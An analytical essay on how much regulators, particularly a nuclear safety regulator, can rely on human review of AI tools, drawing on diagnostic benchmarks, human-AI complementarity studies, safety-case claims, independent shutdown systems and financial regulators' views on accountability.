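AI has meanwhile overtaken people on more tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of experts, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that it was right in 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases, while physicians were right in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model also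 matched and often outperformed doctors in a study that included real emergency patients.

The Microsoft figures compare the system with physicians working without it, so they don't show what happens when physicians can overrule it. Still, there might be little room for useful overrides. If the system and the physician made mistakes independently, only the system would be right in 53% of the hard cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). A physician who disagreed with the system would have to recognise those few cases among many more in which the system was right.

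*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining their judgments gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found that, with AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Jain and colleagues had more success using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, which worked better than relying on either alone.

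Overriding the tool tends to reduce accuracy when the tool is better than the reviewer and the reviewer can't identify its mistakes. But accuracy only measures how often mistakes happen, and a safety regulator should also consider how serious they are. If missing a real flaw is much worse than asking the applicant a needless question, a reviewer can be wrong in most of her overrides and still do more good than harm.

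This suggests letting a single reviewer question anything the tool accepts, but requiring a second person's agreement to dismiss one of its warnings. Applicants would have to answer more unnecessary questions, so the agency would need to monitor how many there were.

### What test scores leave open

If an AI tool scored 83% on old applications and reviewers scored 36%, that would not be enough reason to let the tool decide new ones. Each of Microsoft's test cases had an expected diagnosis to mark answers against, but many contested applications have no such answer. Two reviewers could agree that a plant has a 20% chance of breaching a river's temperature limit and still disagree about whether to approve it, because one gives more weight to the fish and the other to the electricity. A better forecast wouldn't settle that disagreement. The law gives someone the authority to settle it, and that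 person has to give reasons that others can challenge.

Even when a novel application has a right answer, test scores may be a poor guide to whether the tool will find it. Adelard notes that AI tends to perform better on kinds of input that were common in its training data, so a claim about its performance depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of familiar applications and 40% of novel ones, and one application in 50 is novel. Its overall score is about 94%, and a regulator who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the tool gets most novel applications wrong.

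People won't necessarily do better than an AI tool on novel cases. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, with cases unlike those the AI had learned from. When neither the tool nor the reviewer has a track record on a new kind of reactor, the regulator needs more evidence, such as a physical experiment or a period of restricted operation.

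Microsoft used individual physicians as the comparison group. EconoTimes points out that the test didn't include specialist teams or establish whether patients would do better. A power uprate review involves specialists from 17 NRC branches, so a fair test would compare the tool with all of them together.

Test scores are more useful for dividing up the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since the experiments may have differed in other ways, but it supports letting a tool with a good record check whether required analyses are present while reviewers concentrate on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

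### Safeguards that don't depend on a person

Adelard describes three claims that a company could make about an AI component in its safety case:

- nothing bad happens when the AI fails;
- something else, either automatic or human, prevents the harm;
- the AI removes more serious risks than it creates.

A company can support the first claim by limiting what the AI can affect. Bye gives the example of a machine-learning controller that maintained the level in a tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller couldn't be used. If such a controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use. For instance, they could show that a cooling valve is safe at every position between 40% and 60% open, then let an AI move it only within that range, with a mechanical stop at each end. They would also have to limit the valve's speed, since small disturbances in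 the input can make an AI's output swing back and forth.

Tighter limits make a system easier to justify but leave less for the AI to improve. Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe within safe limits, so the company still has to show that the AI is worth having.

A regulator can limit its own tools in the same way. The NRC's prompt for project managers sorts sections of an application by how much scrutiny they need. If the tool could only increase the scrutiny a section gets, a mistake would waste some of a reviewer's time but couldn't hide a weak analysis.

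Independent conventional protection supports the second claim. The safety case can then rest on the conventional system, and the AI can be much less reliable. Suppose an AI controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100,000 years. But if one in 100 of the AI's failures comes from a faulty sensor that also feeds the shutdown system, harm occurs about once in 1,000 years. The shared sensor makes harm about 100 times more frequent, so the regulator should look for shared parts before it considers the failure rates.

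Some systems can also go to a safe state automatically when a monitor detects trouble. A monitor can check that the AI's inputs are within the range engineers tested, that its internal signals look normal or that its outputs stay within limits. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on the same training data as the AI. It also expects most handovers to go to a person, since a conventional system usually can't do the AI's job. Handing over to a person brings back the difficulties of takeover, so automatic shutdown is preferable wherever stopping is safe.

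Stopping can be unsafe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. A regulator can usually leave an application undecided, but delay is risky if the application is for a safety improvement that the plant needs soon. Too many false alarms could also cancel out the AI's benefit.

A second independent analysis works best for reviewers. Running another copy of the same AI isn't enough, because the copies share their faults. Adelard adds that training a second version on reordered data has unpredictable effects and doesn't protect against errors in the data. A specialist who recalculates the peak fuel temperature with a conventional code, without seeing the AI's result, is much less likely to repeat its mistake. Both could still be wrong if the applicant supplied the wrong pipe dimensions, so the specialist should take the inputs from the original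 drawings.

### Who answers for the whole process

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important than having a person check each AI output, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The regulators considered such checks an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they had the technology.

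The Bank of England (2026) summarised meetings in late 2025 at which banks and insurers had raised similar doubts. Participants noted that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Firms have an interest in avoiding expensive checks, but their argument has merit. A senior official who answers for the whole process has a reason to ask whether reviewers have time to check the tool's outputs.

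The weakness of this position is that holding an official accountable doesn't ensure that anyone detects errors. Unless the official has someone who can recognise a wrong output, the first sign of trouble will be the harm itself. A European Banking Authority official made a related demand in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), saying that human bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how they are using AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that Britain's rules on senior managers' responsibility fully settle who is accountable when an AI tool decides by itself.

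How far an agency can replace individual checks with oversight of the process depends on how much harm one error can do. A bank that makes a million small decisions can recheck a sample, find that 2% are wrong and compensate the customers. Sampling works badly for rare, serious errors. If one of a review team's 1,600 outputs a year contains such an error and a specialist rechecks 100 at random, the specialist has only a one in 16 chance of seeing it. A nuclear regulator should therefore have someone check every finding that could cause serious harm by itself, and sample the rest.

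Accountability and human checks are compatible. In June 2026, members of a Bank of England group on AI still listed a human in the loop as a useful feature, along with deliberate attempts to make the system fail and auditable records of decisions (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

### A search aid and a shutdown function

A regulator can work out how much to count on human intervention both for a tool that searches past rulings for a reviewer and for an AI monitor that shuts down a reactor when a cooling pump stops.

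| | Document-search aid | Plant-protection function |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Days or weeks | Seconds |
| Can a person recognise an error? | Usually, if a ruling doesn't apply; rarely, if one is missing | Rarely, in the time available |
| Immediate effect of an error | The reviewer reads the wrong ruling or misses one | The reactor keeps running when it should stop |
| Main safeguard | The reviewer's own reading and a separate search | A conventional shutdown circuit |

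Suppose that in 1,000 searches the tool cites 50 rulings that don't apply and misses 50 that do. A reviewer who reads every cited ruling rejects 45 of the irrelevant ones but remembers only five of the missing ones. The agency can therefore rely heavily on her to catch irrelevant rulings, but very little to catch missing ones. If a colleague then runs an ordinary keyword search and finds 30 of the other 45 missing rulings, 20 of the original 100 errors remain. Human judgment can be the main safeguard for this tool, as long as the reviewer has time to read the rulings and someone searches separately for missing ones.

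Suppose the reactor's AI monitor fails to act once in 100 demands, and the regulator will accept one failure in 10,000. Operators would have to step in successfully in at least 99 of every 100 cases that the monitor missed. If 18 of 20 crews succeeded in a simulator, the best estimate of the combined failure rate would be one in 1,000 demands, ten times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than 1% of the time, the plant's owner would need 299 exercises without a single failure. If the reactor has to shut down within two seconds, the regulator should not count on the crew, however well it performs in slower exercises.

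A conventional circuit that fails once in 10,000 demands would meet the requirement without relying on the AI or the operators. The AI could then provide early warnings instead, as long as it can't block the circuit and uses separate sensors. If the reactor would otherwise need an emergency shutdown once a year, and operators used the warnings to prevent half of these, the circuit would fail when needed about once in 20,000 years instead of once in 10,000. If the AI or the operators then failed completely, the risk would only return to the level the regulator had already accepted.
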